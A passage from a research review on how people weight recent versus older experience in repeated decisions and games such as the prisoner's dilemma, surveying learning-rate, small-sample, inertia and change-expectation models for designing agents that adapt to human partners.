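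Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, replied with a model that differs only in that, before each choice, the person draws m past trials at random and compares the options' average payoffs in that sample. The rule for errors is the same, so both models have two parameters per person. They estimated the parameters from a person's choices at some tax levels and used them to predict the same person's choices at another. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people, or 64%. (The share of people with a low λ is also 64%, but this is a coincidence.) For many people the two models scored about the same.

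The clearest difference between people and the fitted running average was in how strongly choices depended on the latest trial. Erev and colleagues measured how often people chose an option after it had just paid best, and subtracted how often they chose it after other trials. At the lower tax, for example, people chose the safe option of 0.6 on 41% of trials after it had paid best and on 24% of the others, a difference of 0.17. The running average predicted 63% and 21%, a difference of 0.42. Across all the comparisons, the median difference was 0.16 for people and 0.41 for the running average. The sampling model came close to the observed figure.

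Randomly sampling past trials from memory produces some recency because the latest trial can be one of those recalled. With ten draws from fifty trials, it has about an 18% chance of being in the sample, and a single loss of 20 is then enough to change the comparison.

Spektor and Wulff had anticipated part of this reply. They noted that for people with a low λ, a slowly changing average, a large random sample and the complete record with some noise all predict nearly the same choices when payoffs are stable. Their case rests on the myopic third, because random draws from a long record would seldom include the latest trial. Erev and colleagues accept that people differ a great deal, but the observed reactions do not show the two clusters that the running average predicts. λ was also unstable. When they fitted one λ to each of the three groups of participants, whose safe options paid different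 amounts, they got 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99. The corresponding sample sizes were 20, 20 and 10. If λ described how people remember, it shouldn't change from nearly 0 to nearly 1 because the safe option pays less.

Erev and colleagues note that better predictions don't prove that people literally draw random memories. Another group, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), found more direct support in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*. They compared a standard running average with a model in which people draw on individual past outcomes at the moment of choice. The second model fitted both people's choices and the related brain activity better. In a further experiment, they could bias choices by incidentally reminding people of particular past choices, which is hard to explain if people keep only one number per option.

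### How inertia gets into the learning rate

Neither model repeats its choices as often as people do. In the four conditions that Erev and colleagues examined, people repeated their previous choice on 78% to 83% of trials. The running-average model predicted 53% to 66%, and the sampling model predicted 58% to 71%.

Some of that repetition is ordinary learning, since a person who has found the better option has good reason to stay with it. *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* reports that repetition increased over 100 choices and was more common when one option was clearly better, as we would expect if people were learning. But people also repeated choices more when they lost points for switching. A repetition rate of 80% is therefore an upper limit on how often people act from inertia in the strict sense, which means repeating a choice whatever its outcome.

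In a model without inertia, other parts of the model have to account for the extra repetition. In the high-tax version above, the high-risk option looks best after nearly every trial, so someone who keeps choosing it out of habit will look like someone who follows the latest outcome, and the estimate of λ goes up. If a person stays with an option that has just done badly, the model can fit this only with a low λ, which gives more weight to older, better outcomes, or with random error. Habit can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the payoffs.

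Erev and colleagues showed the effect with simulated agents who chose between nothing and a gamble that paid 5 with a probability of 30% and lost 1 otherwise. The agents followed the latest outcome almost exclusively, with a λ of 0.99 and errors on 1% of trials. Some also repeated their previous choice regardless of the latest outcome, either on half of the trials or on 90% of them. All the agents gambled about 30% of the time. The table shows the results Erev and colleagues got when they fitted a running average that left out this inertia.

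| Probability of repeating the last choice | Estimated λ | Estimated error rate | Gambling rate according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 48% |

The estimate of λ is misleading because it is the same in every row. An agent in the last row consults the latest outcome on only one trial in ten, but a researcher looking only at λ would call it extremely responsive to recent events. Because the model treats the habit as random error, it predicts far too much gambling. The sampling model did better in the same test. It recovered the correct sample size of one in all three cases, and its predicted gambling rate rose only from 32% to 37%.

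A high λ estimated without an inertia term is therefore weak evidence of a short memory. This doesn't undermine Spektor and Wulff's finding of a myopic group, because the people in that group did respond to accidents on the next trial.

### A response that falls and then rises again

A more basic problem is that the running average mispredicts when a rare event affects later choices. In experiments where people choose between a safe option and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and then see both payoffs, their response to that outcome is weakest about three trials later. The response then grows and, according to Erev, is strongest 11 to 16 trials after the outcome. Psychologists call this the wavy recency effect.

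A constant discount can't produce such a wave, because an outcome's weight in a running average can only shrink as the outcome gets older. A window and a random sample can't produce it either, as the table shows for a rare outcome and a record of about 50 trials.

| | 1 trial later | 3 trials later | 12 trials later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in a running average with λ = 0.3 | 30% | 15% | 0.6% |
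| Weight in a window of three trials | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Chance of being a single random draw | 2% | 2% | under 2% |
| People's response | falling | weakest | near its strongest |

The pattern differs somewhat when people see only the payoff of the option they chose. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) analyzed a wide set of such experiments. After a gamble brought a rare success, people were relatively likely to gamble again on the next trial. They were least likely to do so on the trial after that, and the tendency then rose for about 15 trials before declining. Rare losses did not produce this wavy pattern in these experiments. People who avoid a gamble after a loss stop seeing what it pays, which may interrupt the usual response.

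*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* explains the wave by assuming that people look for patterns. Before choosing, they think back to earlier occasions when the same sequence of outcomes had just occurred, and pick whatever did best on those occasions. Erev works through an example with a gamble that loses 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise wins 1, against a certain payoff of 0. The gamble loses slightly on average. Now consider trial 64, and let two occasions count as similar if the three preceding outcomes were the same:

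- If none of the last three outcomes was a loss, the person can draw on about 44 similar occasions. The gamble's average over these is positive with a probability of 49.5%.
- If one of them was a loss, there are fewer than five similar occasions. So few will often include no loss at all, and the probability that the gamble looks good rises to about 59% or 60%.

A recent loss therefore makes people more willing to gamble, because it puts them in a situation they have rarely seen. Once the loss is more than three trials old, people rely on the larger set of past occasions again and become less willing to gamble. This accounts for the low point after three trials, but the late peak is harder to explain. The observed wave was stronger than these sequence rules predicted, and the best-fitting model also required the assumption that people sometimes follow trends.

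Here the last few outcomes serve as a cue for searching a much longer record, as they do for the "order k" buyers described earlier. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) obtained their best fit when the cue was the sequence of the last four outcomes. An observer could easily conclude that a person who reacts to the last four outcomes in this way remembers only those four.

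Random sampling is a good approximation of people's choices mainly when payoffs have no pattern to find. In a thought experiment by Erev and colleagues, one option pays 4 on every fifth trial and loses 1 on all others, while the other option always pays 0. Most people would presumably choose the first option on trial 100. With the parameters estimated from the tax experiments, the random-sampling model gives this choice a probability of only 29%, and the running-average model gives it 15%.

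Payoffs that change without warning would seem to favor relying on recent outcomes, and Spektor and Wulff recommend tasks with sudden reversals as a better test. Earlier findings on such changes are mixed. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) describes research in which people had difficulty noticing changes and relied too much on their first experiences as well as their latest ones.

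### Prediction contests and learned models

Researchers can keep adjusting a model to fit choices they have already seen. Choice-prediction competitions prevent this by withholding some of the data until everyone has submitted a model. Erev and colleagues recall that the organizers first set up these competitions to compare different running-average models. Models in which people remember many experiences but use only a few for each choice performed better than the running averages.

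Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report on a 2018 contest. The organizers published people's choices in 210 pairs of gambles and asked for predictions of the average choices in 60 more. Twenty teams submitted models in time. The winner used machine learning, with the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools") among its inputs. BEAST assumes that people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the probability of regretting a choice.

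Plonsky and colleagues measure a model's accuracy by how many people one would have to observe for their average choices to predict the next person's choices as well as the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based largely on BEAST came second with 22.7, and the only entry that used no psychological theory came sixteenth with 15.2. They report that the winning model also does better than deep learning on large data sets. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, they conclude that psychological theory improves predictions even when data are plentiful.

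These results are weaker evidence about memory than the ranking might suggest. The contest scored models on how well they predicted a population's average choices, and a model can do this well while describing almost no individual, as with Spektor and Wulff's single λ of 0.16. BEAST also combines several mechanisms, so its success doesn't show which of them is responsible.

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) addressed memory more directly by letting neural networks learn the rule from the data. Its 862 participants made more than 600,000 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The models then predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data, a task on which guessing would be right 25% of the time.

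The best running-average model, which included forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, predicted 60.6% of choices correctly. A network free to use the past in any way predicted 68.3%. Eckstein and colleagues then relaxed the running average one assumption at a time to see where the difference came from:

- A network that could learn any formula for combining the old estimate with the new payoff reached 60.8%, no real improvement.
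- When the update could also depend on the estimates for the other options, accuracy rose to 65.4%.
- With a separate memory of past payoffs and choices, it reached 68.3%, the same as the unrestricted network.

The first result is the most informative for the dispute about λ, because it means that no other rule for updating one number per option would have helped, whether or not it used a constant λ. The running average lacked information about the past. In the successful model, some parts of the memory tracked only the last few payoffs, while others reflected the entire history.

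People's choices also departed from averaging. They were more likely to stay with an option when its payoff had risen, as if they expected the trend to continue. Averaging, whether with a discount, a window or a random sample, would instead make someone more likely to stay after payoffs of 80 and then 70 than after 60 and then 70. People also repeated the same choice 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 1.3 by chance, and sometimes tried all four options one after another.

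Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so part of the network's advantage could come from inferring what kind of person was making the choices. They concluded from additional analyses that this may contribute to their main results but does not explain them. Their study also can't show how many people use each kind of memory.

### How many people fit each claim

Strict **bounded recall** has the least support. Even in Spektor and Wulff's interpretation, which favors it most, only about a third of people acted on little more than their last one or two outcomes, and the sampling model and the effect of inertia both cast doubt on that figure. Offers to the computerized seller did depend mainly on the latest round, but that result was for the group as a whole. A wave that peaks more than ten trials after an event is hard to reconcile with recall limited to a few trials.

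**Recency weighting** holds in a weak form. The latest outcome usually has some effect on the next choice, but in the tax experiments this effect was less than half of what the running average predicted. A constant λ close to 1 is therefore a poor default for a person we know nothing else about.

When payoffs are stable and have no pattern, the best-supported claim about memory is that people **rely on small samples** of their experience. This assumption gave better predictions for about two thirds of the people in the tax experiments, though often by a small margin. When payoffs have a pattern, people seem to use experiences that resemble the current situation, which can be old.

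**Inertia** is widespread. About four in five choices in those experiments repeated the previous one. Some of that repetition is learning, so the share of people who repeat choices regardless of the outcome is uncertain. A model of human choices should still include inertia, at least to keep it from distorting the rest of the model.

The experiments don't test finite memory states. Eckstein and colleagues found that one number per option is too little to describe what people retain, but a person with a limited number of well-chosen memory states could retain much more than that.

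## Why would people give recent experience more weight?

People's latest outcomes usually have some effect on their next choice, and there are two main explanations. People may forget most of what they have seen or be unable to process it all. Or they may be right to trust recent evidence more, because the things they learn about keep changing. Under the first explanation, how far back a person draws on experience depends mostly on that person, while under the second it also depends on how steadily the AI agent behaves.

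### Limited recall does not favor recent rounds by itself

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, model a person who recalls a random part of their past. After t rounds, each past experience comes to mind with probability

min(1, m/t)

independently of the others. Here m is the average number of experiences the person recalls once the record is long (the paper calls it k). With m = 5, each experience has a 5% chance of coming to mind after 100 rounds and a 0.5% chance after 1,000. The person treats whatever they recall as if nothing else had happened, and picks the option that then looks best. Different memories come to mind in the next round, so the person's choices keep varying however long they play.

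This helps explain why reminders work. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a study in which reminders increased gym visits by 27% among people who had gone less often than the median, and had no measurable effect on the others. In their model, people who go often will probably recall a good visit without a reminder.

But in the basic model, round 1 is as likely to come to mind as round 100, so the model produces reliance on small samples without recency. Fudenberg and colleagues add recency in an extension, where the chance of recall rises from m/t to (m + r)/t for experiences of a kind that occurred in the previous round. With m = r = 5 and t = 100, it doubles from 5% to 10%. Experiences of a kind that the person recalled in the previous round get the same boost, an effect psychologists call rehearsal. Rehearsal can keep old events influential, because a person who thought about an early failure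 in the last round is more likely to think about it again in this one.

If forgetting is the problem, a written record should help. Fudenberg and colleagues predict that people will underreact to evidence more when they see it piece by piece without a record. However, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that records of past outcomes helped little, which suggests that their buyers had more trouble using the information than remembering it.

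### What happens when working memory is full

Psychologists have tried to measure the memory limit more directly with a task in which people learn which of three responses goes with each of several pictures. They vary the number of pictures and the number of trials before the same picture returns. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* explains that they do this because increasing either number makes it harder to rely on working memory but should not affect a process that learns slowly from rewards.

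People learn the right response to each picture faster when they have fewer pictures to learn. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* attributes this to greater use of working memory rather than faster reward learning. A high learning rate λ can therefore be a sign that memory is working well. Someone with only two pictures to learn can remember the right response after a single success, so a running average fitted to their responses would have a λ near 1. With six pictures, the same person improves gradually and appears to have a low λ.

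Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven data sets with 594 participants and concluded that the slow process doesn't learn from rewards at all. Five of the data sets included sets of six pictures. In four of those five, people with six pictures to learn no longer reliably avoided wrong responses they had already tried. The best model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture, right or wrong. Habit alone can't lead people to the right response, but it can take over once they have found it using working memory.

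This habit resembles inertia but is tied to a particular picture. If the result carries over to shared tasks, a person with too much to keep track of may repeat old choices more often instead of following the agent's latest move more closely.

### Why a changing world makes old evidence less useful

The second explanation applies even to someone with a perfect memory. Suppose a robot plays R with some unknown probability, and a person initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first gives R a probability of 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, this becomes 2/3 after one R and 1/3 after one L. In both cases, the new prediction is one third of the observation (1 for R, 0 for L) plus two thirds of the old prediction.

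Now suppose the person thinks that before each round there is a probability h that the robot has changed, in which case its new probability of playing R could again be anything. If it has changed, the old evidence is worthless and the best prediction is 1/2. If not, the earlier rule still applies. Together these give

new P = h · ½ + (1 − h) · (⅓ · x + ⅔ · old P)

where P is the predicted probability of R and x is the latest observation. This is exact after the first round. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, derived it as an approximation for later rounds and found that it works well unless changes are very rare.

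Each time the person applies the formula, the weight of every earlier observation shrinks by the same factor:

decay per round = ⅔ · (1 − h)

For h = 0.1, the decay is 0.6, and the last four observations get weights of 0.30, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.06, from newest to oldest. The person gives recent observations more weight even though they haven't forgotten the earlier ones.

The difference is large enough to reverse a choice. In the matching game from the first section, the robot's moves were L L L L R R. The table shows how likely the person thinks the robot is to play R next, after seeing each move.

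| Robot's latest move | Person thinks the robot never changes | Person thinks it changes with probability 0.1 per round (exact) | The same, using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| L | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| L | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| L | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| R | 29% | 41% | 45% |
| R | 38% | 56% | 62% |

Someone who thinks the robot never changes plays L in round seven, and someone who allows for change plays R. Both remember all six moves and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

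Yu and Cohen used this idea to explain an experiment in which six people pressed a button to show whether they saw a small or a large letter "o". The order was random, but people responded faster when the letter continued a run of repetitions or alternations. The effect was as strong in the second half of the experiment as in the first. If people had assumed fixed probabilities, the effect should have weakened as they saw more letters.

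With each new trial, the influence of past trials fell to about 57% of its previous value. Yu and Cohen inferred from a numerical fit that people assumed a 23% chance of change per trial, or about one change every four trials. The simple formula gives about 14%, or one in seven, so the exact figure is uncertain.

It is less clear why people would keep expecting change in an experiment where nothing changes. Yu and Cohen answer that randomness is very hard to recognize for someone who expects change at the start. A learning algorithm they tested needed on the order of 50,000 trials to detect it. But they also mention earlier research in which these effects persisted after people were told that the order was random. Those people may not have believed the experimenter, or the discounting may be automatic.

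### A mental cost can produce the same discount

Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, derived the same exponential discount without assuming that people expect change. In their model, precise beliefs take mental effort, so people accept somewhat vaguer ones. After each round, the person flattens their belief by raising it to the power

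1/(1 + c)

where c is the cost of precision. An observation from ten rounds ago has gone through this flattening ten more times than the latest one, so its weight has shrunk by the same factor ten more times. With c = 2/3, the factor is 0.6, exactly the decay we got from a 10% chance of change.

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues tested the model by asking people which of two lightning rods would be struck next. The probabilities stayed fixed within each block, and participants watched 200 strikes before making any predictions. They still leaned toward the rod that had just been struck. The researchers also estimated each person's rate of forgetting twice, once from blocks with moderate probabilities and once from blocks with extreme ones. The two estimates correlated at 0.75.

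That makes the rate look like a personal trait, but the trait could be how much change a person expects. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't vary how often the probabilities changed. The evidence for a cost of precision is also mixed. A model in which unpredictable environments are costly to represent described about 60% of participants better, but only the precision cost could explain one pattern in how people responded to the third-to-last strike.

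The same ambiguity appears in finance. Shares have historically been cheaper than their returns seem to justify. Weitzman's earlier explanation was that investors start out pessimistic and discard old data because they think the market changes. Fudenberg and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that investors think the market is stable but remember only a few past returns. In both cases, investors use too little evidence at any one time to overcome their initial pessimism.

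### Do people adjust when the world changes more often?

The two explanations are easier to tell apart when experimenters vary how often the situation changes. When changes become more frequent, the weight people give to recent outcomes should rise if it comes from expecting change, but stay the same if it comes from a fixed memory limit.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, had 18 people repeatedly choose between blue and green. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the probabilities switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half started with the volatile phase. People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase whichever phase came first, and their average rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner doing the same task. The Bayesian learner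 also predicted people's choices better than running averages with learning rates fitted to each person.

Yu and Cohen pointed out that one phase had no changes and the other had many, which is a weakness because people may respond to the first change they notice and then settle into a new pattern, without tracking how often changes occur. Reversing the order of the phases doesn't fully answer this objection. But later research supports the general finding. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* cites several studies in which learning rates rose with volatility, and *Affective bias as a rational response* reports that people can adjust separately for wins and losses. People learned faster from whichever was more volatile, which a single memory limit that applies to everything can't explain.

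People also give recent outcomes more weight when outcomes tend to repeat. Jones and Sieck, in *Learning Myopia*, had 100 students diagnose 150 imaginary patients with one of two invented diseases. The chance that a patient had the same disease as the previous patient was 70% for one group, 30% for another, and 50% for a control group. Compared with the control group, the previous patient's disease had more influence on diagnoses in the 70% group and less in the 30% group.

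Students still gave recent cases some extra weight when doing so was useless. In the control group, if two successive patients had the same symptoms, students rated a disease 15 percentage points more likely when the previous patient had it. The previous patient's diagnosis had less influence when the symptoms differed. The recency effect could reflect a memory limit or an expectation of change that students brought from everyday life, where diseases do come in outbreaks.

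In one condition of a second experiment, with 237 students, each patient's disease was more likely to match the previous patient's and less likely to match that of the patient before. Students learned neither pattern. Jones and Sieck concluded that people combine recent outcomes into one impression and don't track each position separately. This conclusion is a problem for partner models that treat the last k moves as separate items. It fits better with the compression that Nikolaidis and colleagues used for the table task, which keeps only the rotation each side used most often.

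Recency can also depend on whether the evidence comes from a single source. In *Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources* (2025), Bagheri, Keramati and colleagues showed people two short bursts of moving dots, half a second or one second apart. One response meant "up or right" and the other "down or left", so an upward burst and a rightward burst supported the same answer. People were more accurate when the clearer burst came last if both bursts moved in the same direction, but the order made no difference if the directions were at right angles.

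If the first burst simply faded from memory, the order should matter in both cases. A longer gap should also have reduced accuracy, but it didn't. Bagheri and colleagues suggest instead that the brain responds more strongly to later evidence when that evidence is consistent with what came before. The study is weak evidence about how people remember a partner's behavior over many rounds, because it concerns perception over a few seconds and had only four participants, though each completed at least 1,200 trials.

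### A trait of the person or a response to the agent

If people give recent experience more weight mainly because of how memory works, a designer can estimate k once for each person and expect it to stay roughly the same with another robot. k could still change with mental load, but it should not depend on how consistently the robot behaves.

If people discount the past because they expect change, k depends partly on the agent's own behavior. Under the formula above, a person who expects a 10% chance of change per round gives the last five moves about 92% of the weight they place on past moves. At a 50% chance, the last two moves get 89%. An agent that keeps adapting therefore shortens its partner's effective memory. If it concludes that its partner soon forgets, it may experiment more freely, which gives the partner more reason to ignore older moves.

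The agent could also measure k at the wrong time. A person may mistake the randomized opening moves of a program like Manipulator for repeated changes of plan and give earlier rounds little weight, then look further back once the program's play becomes steadier. Random moves need not have this effect, though, because learners have to decide whether a surprising outcome reflects chance or a real change, as *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes* explains. Someone who thinks the robot is acting randomly should average over more rounds.

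A long stable period can also make a learner slow to recognize a change. In Behrens and colleagues' simulation, the Bayesian learner had 120 stable trials before the probability of blue fell from 75% to 20%. Fifteen trials later, it was still uncertain whether anything had changed. If a robot has used one rotation for a long time, its partner may similarly be slow to believe it has switched.

The experiments above suggest that both causes contribute. People change how much weight they give to recent outcomes, which a fixed k can't explain. But the recency that remains in stable tasks could come from either cause. None of these experiments involved a partner who was also adapting.

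### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could have each person play the matching game, alternating between two AI partners. One would change its preferred side every 10 rounds on average and the other every 40, and both would play the preferred side 80% of the time. Since both partners change, this avoids the weakness that Yu and Cohen identified. Both would occasionally play the same scripted sequence of a dozen moves, so that researchers could compare people's responses to identical recent evidence.

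The researchers would separately vary memory load by adding partners to keep track of or by showing a running tally of each partner's moves.

| Change in the experiment | Prediction if memory is the limit | Prediction if people expect change |
|---|---|---|
| One partner changes sides more often than the other | Same weight on old moves for both | Less weight on the changeable partner's old moves |
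| More partners to keep track of | Old moves lose weight, or people repeat their own choices more | Little difference |
| Running tally on the screen | Old moves count for more | Little difference |

The analysis should estimate the effect of each past move separately and include inertia. The picture-learning experiments show that a heavier memory load can lower the estimated λ, and a researcher could mistake this decrease for a longer memory.

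The sessions would also have to be long, because people who start out strongly expecting change may need hundreds of rounds to learn that one partner is steadier than the other. In a short session, they would look just like people with a fixed memory limit.

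## How far back do people look when they respond to a partner?

When people choose alone, they can learn from past rounds only how rewarding each option tends to be. With a partner, they can also learn how the other player reacts and use that to decide when to retaliate and when to try cooperating again. A partner's move three rounds ago may therefore matter even if the latest move is known.

Most of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two people play over a computer network, and in each round each chooses to cooperate or defect. After every round the game continues with a fixed probability, so neither player knows which round will be the last. If that probability is 7/8, a game lasts eight rounds on average.

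### Inferring a rule from choices

Researchers see a person's choices but not the rule behind them. Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced a widely used way to estimate which rules a group of people follow:

1. List some candidate rules.
2. For each person and each rule, work out what the rule would have prescribed in every round, given what had actually happened until then.
3. Assume that people sometimes slip, with probability ε. If a rule agrees with a person's choice in n rounds and disagrees in m, it gives those choices a probability of (1 − ε)^n · ε^m.
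4. Find the slip rate and the share of people using each rule that together make everyone's choices most probable.

Suppose a partner plays C, D, C, D, D, where C means cooperate and D means defect. The person cooperates for five rounds and defects in the sixth. The table shows how four rules perform when ε is 0.1.

| Rule | Prescribed moves | Disagreements | Probability of the person's choices |
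|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat: copy the partner's last move | C C D C D D | 2 | 0.0066 |
| Tit-for-two-tats: defect only after two defections in a row | C C C C C D | 0 | 0.53 |
| Grim: defect forever after any defection | C C D D D D | 3 | 0.0007 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 1 | 0.059 |

The choices are 81 times as probable under tit-for-two-tats, which needs two rounds of memory, as under tit-for-tat, which needs one. But if the partner had cooperated throughout, all four rules would have prescribed the same moves, so the method couldn't have distinguished a player who remembers one round from one who remembers ten.

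The method can also find only the rules on its list. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber used a list of 20 rules, including some they added after participants described their own strategies. Their estimates imply that people made mistakes in following their rules on about 9% to 12% of choices.

### Most people fit one-round rules when moves are clear

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to state their strategies directly. Three simple strategies made up the majority: always defect, tit-for-tat and grim. Players can follow any of these by remembering at most the last round, though for grim they must remember their own move as well as their partner's.

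People in the main version of that experiment could only write one-round rules, though in another version they could choose longer ones from a list. Estimates from ordinary play also suggest that most people use short rules. *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017) cites a review by Dal Bó and Fréchette of 17 versions of the game. In 16 of them, five rules that use at most the last round accounted for most of the behavior. In the noise-free games that Fudenberg and colleagues used for comparison, 28% of people fitted a longer rule, leaving 72% for the shorter ones.

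That 72% includes people who always defect, who don't need to remember anything, so it is not the share of people who respond to their partner's latest move. Researchers who have pooled many noise-free experiments agree that about 30% of people almost always defect, and that play depends mostly on the previous round. They disagree about whether the remaining people follow fixed rules or partly randomize.

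### People look further back when a move may be a mistake

Fudenberg and colleagues made the partner's moves harder to interpret. Their 384 participants played games in which the computer sometimes changed a player's move to the opposite one, with a probability of 1/8 in most sessions. Players learned whether the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one their partner had intended.

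A single defection is then ambiguous. A partner who means to cooperate will appear to defect in one round out of eight, but the chance of this happening in two given consecutive rounds is only 1 in 64. Two defections in a row are therefore much stronger evidence of bad intentions than one, but a player who remembers only the last round can't tell the second from the first. Tit-for-tat also looks back only one round, and if both players use it, one accidental defection makes them take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them.

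People waited for more evidence. In games with noise where cooperation could be sustained, they cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without noise. Many participants reported "giving the benefit of the doubt" after one defection and changing course only after two or three.

The share of people whose play fit rules based on more than one previous round rose from 28% without noise to 65% with it. Part of that increase could come from the method, since the mistakes introduced by noise create situations in which longer and shorter rules prescribe different moves. But there was also a large change in how people responded to a first defection, and that measure doesn't depend on a list of rules.

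Noise alone was not enough to make people look further back. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied how much a player's cooperation benefited the partner, relative to what it cost the player. The table shows the sums of their estimates for the games with an error rate of 1/8, counting grim as a one-round rule.

| Benefit of cooperating, divided by its cost | People who always defect | All rules that use at most the last round | Longer rules |
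|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 76% | 24% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 14% | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 23% | 40% | 60% |

With a ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, so a player has little reason to study the partner's intentions. At the higher ratios, cooperation can benefit a player, and most people used more of the past. A window length estimated in one game may therefore be wrong for the same people in another.

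A person who remembers only one round could also look patient by forgiving at random, for example by cooperating after half of the partner's defections. Fudenberg and colleagues tested this by adding such rules to their list of strategies. The results suggested that most of the patience came from longer memory, although the researchers called this test a first step. In a separate analysis that held both players' moves in the last round constant, the odds that a person would cooperate were still about 2.7 times as high if the partner had cooperated two rounds ago.

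The experiment provides less evidence about memories longer than three rounds, because games lasted only about eight rounds and the most patient rules on the list waited for three bad rounds in a row before defecting. Fudenberg and colleagues did test rules that cooperate until the partner's overall share of defections passes some threshold, which would require a record of the whole game, but they found no significant use of them.

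### Long rules that people seldom use

Romero and Rosokha let people build their own strategies from "if this, then that" rules of any length. One rule could be "if both players cooperated in the last two rounds, cooperate again." When several rules fitted the recent history, the computer applied the longest one. People first made choices directly, then built and edited rules while playing, and finally had to let their rules play for them in 30 games. Each game lasted 20 rounds on average.

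Of the 82 people in the analysis, 65 used a rule based on more than the last two rounds at least once. Another 13 used rules based on up to two rounds, and only four never went beyond one. But about 75% of the choices followed rules based on just the last round or on no past rounds.

A long rule does not always change what a person does, because it may call for the same move as a shorter one. Romero and Rosokha ran each complete strategy against the same set of random opponents and grouped strategies that responded alike. About 75% fell into four groups, centered on tit-for-tat, grim, always defect, and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. These four strategies need at most one round of memory.

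The rarely used rules still affected cooperation. Forty people at some point had a rule to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation, perhaps to find out whether they could exploit their partner. Against a partner who follows grim, using such a rule once ends cooperation for good. Romero and Rosokha simulated games between all the strategies, then repeated the simulation without any rules longer than one round. Cooperation stayed at 69% in the first four rounds but rose from 54% to 66% in the last four.

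A model that uses only the previous round could therefore predict most of a person's choices but miss the one that ends cooperation. The standard estimation method can also miss it, because a single unexpected defection looks like a mistake.

These 82 people may not be typical, because Romero and Rosokha excluded 34 others who had answered fewer than 18 of 20 questions about the game and the software correctly. The software may also have led people to write rules they would not otherwise have thought of, although cooperation rates did not differ significantly between people who were building rules and people who were choosing directly.

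### What a memory load changes

If working memory limits how people respond to a partner, keeping it busy should change how they play. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), Milinski and Wedekind had some students play the prisoner's dilemma without interruption, while others played a round of the card-matching game Memory after each round. Without interruption, most students used strategies similar to Pavlov, which in its simplest form repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. The interruptions led more students to use strategies closer to generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but sometimes forgives a defection. Students who kept using Pavlov-like strategies despite the interruptions did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory.

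In their simplest forms, Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat both need only the last round, but Pavlov uses both players' moves while generous tit-for-tat uses only the partner's. So the load seems to have changed how much of the last round people used, and the result is not evidence that they looked back fewer rounds. The classification is also open to question. Fudenberg and colleagues included Pavlov among their candidate strategies but estimated its share at zero in all their games with an error rate of 1/8, including one where it was an equilibrium.

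Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether cognitive load affects cooperation. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners who looked trustworthy or untrustworthy, and then tested whether they remembered who had cheated. The load made no difference to cooperation. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, used a game where players could also punish each other, and had one group continuously classify tones. That group cooperated less and punished less. But this doesn't show that they looked less far back, because a distracted person might cooperate less for other reasons, such as having less attention left to weigh a costly choice. To find out whether people look less far back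 under load, researchers would have to estimate the effect of each past round separately.

### Beliefs about the partner's next move

Economists also use belief learning models to study how people respond to a partner. In these models, a person estimates how likely the partner is to make each move, weighting past rounds by a discount δ as described earlier, and then picks the best reply.

The discount δ affects whether a person keeps cooperating after a partner's lapse. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stags is the better choice if the partner will do so with a probability above 2/3. Suppose the partner has hunted stags eight times and then hunts hares once. At δ = 0.9, the single hare hunt carries 16% of the weight, so the person keeps hunting stags. At δ = 0.5, it carries 50%, so the person switches to hares. The person switches whenever δ is below about 0.68. If the partner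 then hunts stags once more, the person with δ = 0.5 goes back to hunting stags.

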